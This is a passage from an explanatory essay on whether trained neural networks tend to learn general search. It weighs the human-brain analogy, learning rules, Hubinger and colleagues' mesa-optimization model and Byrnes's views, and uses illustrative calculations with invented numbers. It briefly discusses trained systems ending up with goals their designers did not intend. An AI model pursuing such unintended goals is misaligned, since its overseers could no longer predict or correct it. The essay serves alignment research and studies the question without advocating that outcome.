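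The DRC would be a good subject for the full experiment because researchers now know what its search circuit looks like. They could train copies with full credit, with credit for only the last pass through the layers, with e-prop, and with a rule that relies on the network settling. They could then check whether copies that solve the same share of levels all have channels that hold a plan, weights that extend it from both ends, and a way to choose between routes. They could also test the copies on larger boards, since a copy that had learned a collection of heuristics could match the others on the boards it trained on and still fail on larger ones.

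## What human minds show about trained networks if the learning rules differ

Without that experiment, the human mind is still the best example of general search arising in a system that learns. People who cite it rarely spell out the inference from humans to networks. In full, it goes like this:

1. Humans have general search.
2. They acquire it largely by learning within a lifetime.
3. Trained networks learn in a relevantly similar way.
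4. Therefore, networks that become capable enough will tend to acquire general search.

It is hard to dispute that humans have general search, since people like Benito manage to do so many unfamiliar jobs. The learning rule matters mainly to the claim that networks learn in a relevantly similar way, meaning similar in whatever determines whether search forms. If the task, data and architecture determine that, a brain and a network can use different rules and still be relevantly similar. But if the learning rule determines it, the similarity requires the cortex to follow the gradient closely. Song and colleagues propose that the brain learns in a fundamentally different way from current AI. Anyone who agrees with them and still relies on the human case has to believe that this difference has little effect on what is learned.

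Billions of people have learned to plan, but presumably all with much the same learning rule. They are good evidence of what that rule produces in varied circumstances, and almost no evidence about other rules. Brains and networks also differ in architecture, objectives, size and experience, and each of these differences could also weaken the inference from human minds to trained networks.

### Evolution as the training process

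Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of a learned system that searches, but in their example the searcher was produced by evolution, not by learning during childhood. Evolution selected organisms for how well they passed on their genes. Because human brains search for ways to reach goals, though, people can do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and can pursue goals that conflict with passing on their genes, such as not having children. A footnote calls the comparison only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

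In this version of the argument, natural selection plays the role of backpropagation and the cortex's learning rule is part of what it produced, so it hardly matters whether the cortex approximates backpropagation. But natural selection differs from backpropagation even more than any proposed cortical rule does, because it uses no gradients and changes DNA instead of synapses.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that DNA has to specify the brain indirectly, which pushes evolution toward compact designs. A search procedure is compact because it can work out good behaviour when needed instead of storing it all in advance. Training sets every weight in a network directly, so it lacks this "information funnel". So humans may have acquired search partly because of a pressure that ordinary training does not apply.

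Their main argument for expecting search in networks does not depend on humans. It uses a simple model in which training has a limited amount of "optimization power", P, measured in bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidate ways of behaving. The world contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can spend its bits on tuning responses, which means dividing them among the N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

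(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this as large as possible. Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f, but some invented numbers show how the model works. Let P be 10,000, and let the cost of search be either x² or ten times that.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from search, if it costs x² | Bits per situation from search, if it costs 10x² |
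|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 of 1,003 | 0.5 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 of 125 | 5 of 103 |
| 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 32 of 32 |

In this model, a network relies almost entirely on tuned responses when it faces few kinds of situation, and almost entirely on search when it faces many. The learning rule affects f, the amount of training needed to build search, since a rule that assigns credit poorly to the steps of a search would need more training to build one. With 100 kinds of situation, the higher f cuts the contribution of search tenfold, but with 1,000, the network relies entirely on search at either value of f. If this model is roughly right, varied enough training could produce search even under a rule that makes search hard to learn.

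In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Thane Ruthenis makes a similar argument without the mathematics. The real world keeps putting agents in new situations, where they cannot have memorized the right response. If failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure toward general search. The pressure comes from the environment, so it would apply under any learning rule.

But pressure toward search does not guarantee that training can find it, an issue Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent and evolution both work by small local changes, so they need a path to the search procedure along which performance improves more or less steadily. Such a path may not exist if a large part of the procedure has to be in place before it helps at all. Which paths exist depends partly on the learning rule. In the corridor example, the rule that gave credit only to the last step could not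 reach the correct solution.

The learning rule also matters to the argument that training favours search because a search procedure is simple. In another comment on johnswentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov objected that gradient descent favours small weights, not short descriptions. In the example of the unit with two weights, gradient descent settled on 0.80 and 0.40, whose squares add up to 0.80. The proportional rule ended close to 1 and 0, a solution that is easier to describe ("copy the first input") but whose squares add up to 1. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be roughly equivalent in large networks, and sketched the mathematics. If Vendrov is right, it is harder to predict whether backpropagation favours search.

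### What a child learns and what is built in

The claim that humans acquire general search by learning has its own difficulties. Steve Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's two subsystems appeared earlier, defends a version of it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. A system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience, like a network that starts with random weights. Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and striatum (about 80%) and the cerebellum (about another 10%).

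Byrnes cites researchers who argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements, and that developmental psychologists have often credited it with behaviour that the brainstem produces. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret because a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from, and some learning may begin in the womb. Byrnes also argues that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. If so, the differences between the parts that adults use for vision, language and planning must come mostly from what each part learned.

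Learning from scratch is not the same as starting as a blank slate. Byrnes lists several things that genes could supply to the cortex:

- the learning algorithm, which changes the connections
- the inference algorithm, which determines what signals to send at each moment, given what the cortex has learned
- the large-scale wiring
- settings such as how fast each region learns

The inference algorithm could include search. In a 2021 essay, Byrnes describes the neocortex as running an algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and takes "foresighted actions" that tend to lead to reward. If the foresight is part of the innate algorithm, a child has to learn what the world is like and what to want, but not how to search. The child would resemble the strongest chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which programmers wrote the tree search and training supplied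 the heuristics that guide it. Such a child would be poor evidence that training alone produces search circuits like the one in the Sokoban network.

However, Byrnes thinks some reasoning is learned. He argues in the same essay that a learning system can learn a chain of reasoning the way it learns a sequence of actions. People may start with a basic ability to look ahead and then learn more elaborate planning. It is unknown how much of general search is built in and how much is learned.

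In networks that settle into a stable state, it may not be possible to separate the learning rule from how the network computes. In O'Reilly's model, the same two-way connections let the cortex settle on an interpretation and carry the changes in activity that it learns from. A brain that learned this way would get a form of search along with its learning rule. Backpropagation doesn't provide this, because it only computes gradients for whatever network an engineer has built.

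### Two analogies for building AI

Byrnes wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across many kinds of task. Byrnes argues against the expectation that an automated search will design an AGI's way of learning and thinking from scratch, as evolution did for the brain, and that the result will then run without further help from the search. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to computer code.

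| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

In this picture, the engineers who write the code play the role of evolution. Byrnes points out that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that inventors of flying machines studied birds instead of breeding thousands of generations of them. Automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they follow fairly simple principles but may take weeks to run. If each test took months, a search could not run enough tests to design anything complicated.

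This analogy supports the inference from humans to networks better than the analogy with evolution does, because it compares learning with learning, but it also makes the inference more sensitive to the learning rule. The rule belongs in the top row of the table, with the genome and the code, so replacing the cortex's rule with backpropagation means running a different program. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk compares Byrnes's learning subsystem to a network that starts with random weights, but a network can start that way and still learn by a different rule from the cortex's.

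One commenter on the essay objected by citing a 2021 study in which an evolutionary search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future reward. Byrnes replied that people had written most of the program, that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of it, and that the researchers had made sure the method was among the options. Another commenter argued that training had already produced something that learns, because GPT-3, the large language model of the time, could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it.

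Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that the disagreement was about whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without changing its weights after training. Byrnes doubted that it could. Someone who starts repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected facts about chains and gears, and Byrnes thought only changes to synapses could store them in a form that is easy to search and build on. Shah thought an external memory, or a recurrent network with a very large internal state, could do this too.

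The answer affects how much the learning rule matters. If Shah is right, a trained network can learn new things through a second learning procedure that runs in its activity and need not resemble backpropagation. A network trained by backpropagation could then learn much as a person does, provided that training finds such a procedure. If Byrnes is right, a person's synapses change the whole time they are working out a hard problem, so the learning rule is part of how people think. A network with a different rule would then differ from people while solving a problem, as well as in how it was trained.

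Shah also thought the evolution analogy was a good illustration of how a trained system could end up with goals its designers did not intend, but not of how people will build AGI. Byrnes answered that the essay was only about how people will build AGI.

### Backpropagation as evidence about timelines

A 2018 LessWrong post, *Brains and backprop*, asked whether the learning rule in brains can tell us how soon human-level AI will arrive. Human brains then outperformed deep learning at many tasks, using about as much power as a laptop and far less training data. The post offered two explanations. Either brains have a "secret sauce", a better learning algorithm that researchers have yet to discover, or existing methods need only more engineering and better hardware. Its author thought that finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation could settle the matter:

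| Backpropagation in brains | Implication according to the post |
|---|---|
| Impossible for cells to do | Unclear |
| Possible, but evolution could not have reached it | Unclear |
| Evolution could have reached it, but brains do not use it | Probably a secret sauce, so human-level AI is far off |
| Brains use it | Probably no secret sauce, so human-level AI is near |

The post compares the second case to wheels. An animal with wheels might be physically possible, but it is hard to see how one could evolve. If the same were true of backpropagation, its absence from brains would not show that evolution had produced anything better. The third case does suggest that brains use something better, but only if evolution would have produced backpropagation had it been the best method available. That is a strong assumption, because the best rule for a computer need not be the best one for neurons.

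One commenter replied that the question should be whether brains use gradient descent, not whether they use backpropagation. Calculating a gradient means solving a large set of simple linear equations. Backpropagation solves them by starting at the output and working back, but other methods exist, and some are better suited to parallel hardware. By this standard, more kinds of brains would count as similar to trained networks. But the standard can become too broad, because so many learning rules count as gradient descent under the theorem by Shoji and colleagues.

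Another commenter argued that the post put too much weight on learning algorithms and too little on knowledge representation, or how a system stores what it knows. Linguists have long argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from nothing, and so must be born with some of it. If so, finding that children use backpropagation would explain little about how they learn to talk. The commenter also cited Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which Hinton designed to represent objects in three dimensions. Hinton thinks people do this and ordinary convolutional networks do not, though both kinds of network learn by backpropagation.

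Language models have since weakened the example from grammar. They learn to write grammatical sentences without any built-in grammar, though from vastly more language than a child hears. The general point still holds, because two systems with the same learning rule can represent what they know differently. Showing that the cortex uses backpropagation would therefore remove one reason to doubt the inference from human search to search in trained networks, but would not establish it. People might still be able to plan because of how the brain represents goals and actions, or because of an innate search procedure.

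When someone asked the post's author years later whether their views had changed, they replied that they had not thought about the question since.

### Proof that search is possible and evidence that it is likely

The human case can show that general search is possible, or it can suggest that networks are likely to acquire it. One example is enough to show possibility. Human brains are physical systems that learn, and they can find plans for an enormous range of goals, so a physical learning system can have general search without unlimited computing power. This is true whatever learning rule the synapses use, but it does not quite show that backpropagation can produce general search.

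Human minds must be a fair sample of what learning systems produce to show that search is likely, so they are weaker evidence if the learning rule determines which algorithm forms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable network has a 90% chance of acquiring general search if the rule does not matter, because the human case then applies to networks too, and a 30% chance if the rule does matter, because there are other reasons to expect search. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely one thinks it is that the rule matters.

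| Credence that the rule does not matter | Calculation | Probability of general search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 42% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 78% |

The inputs are not estimates, so the results aren't either. But the calculation shows that two people who disagree only about the learning rule could reach results 36 percentage points apart.

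The credence that the learning rule does not matter depends on two judgments. The rule makes no difference if the cortex follows the gradient closely enough to learn what a network trained by backpropagation would, or if it does not but other rules lead to the same algorithms. Someone might give the first a 40% chance and, if it is false, give the second a 50% chance. Their credence would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, and the probability of general search would be 72%. Evidence about brains bears on the first judgment, and experiments that compare learning rules in artificial networks bear on the second.

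A difference in learning rules mostly makes the human case less informative, so the 30% estimate has to rest on other evidence. The difference doesn't have to count against search in networks. If the cortex follows the gradient only roughly and people still learn to search, search might be easier to learn with exact gradients. The Sudoku networks did better when training gave credit to more of their internal steps, as this view would predict. Someone persuaded by this argument could raise the estimate a lot, perhaps even above 90%, while someone who thinks that settling gives brains a form of search without learning might lower it.

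Direct evidence about networks could make most of this unnecessary. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares arguing from broad analogies to arguing that a particular war must have had fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. Almost any direct evidence about that war would outweigh the general pattern. Similarly, the circuits that researchers found in the Sokoban networks are better evidence that backpropagation can produce narrow search than anything we know about people. If similar evidence for general search raised the 30% to 80%, the three results would become 82%, 85% and 88%, and the learning rule in the cortex would hardly affect the forecast. Researchers have not found such a circuit for general search, so the human case is still some evidence there.
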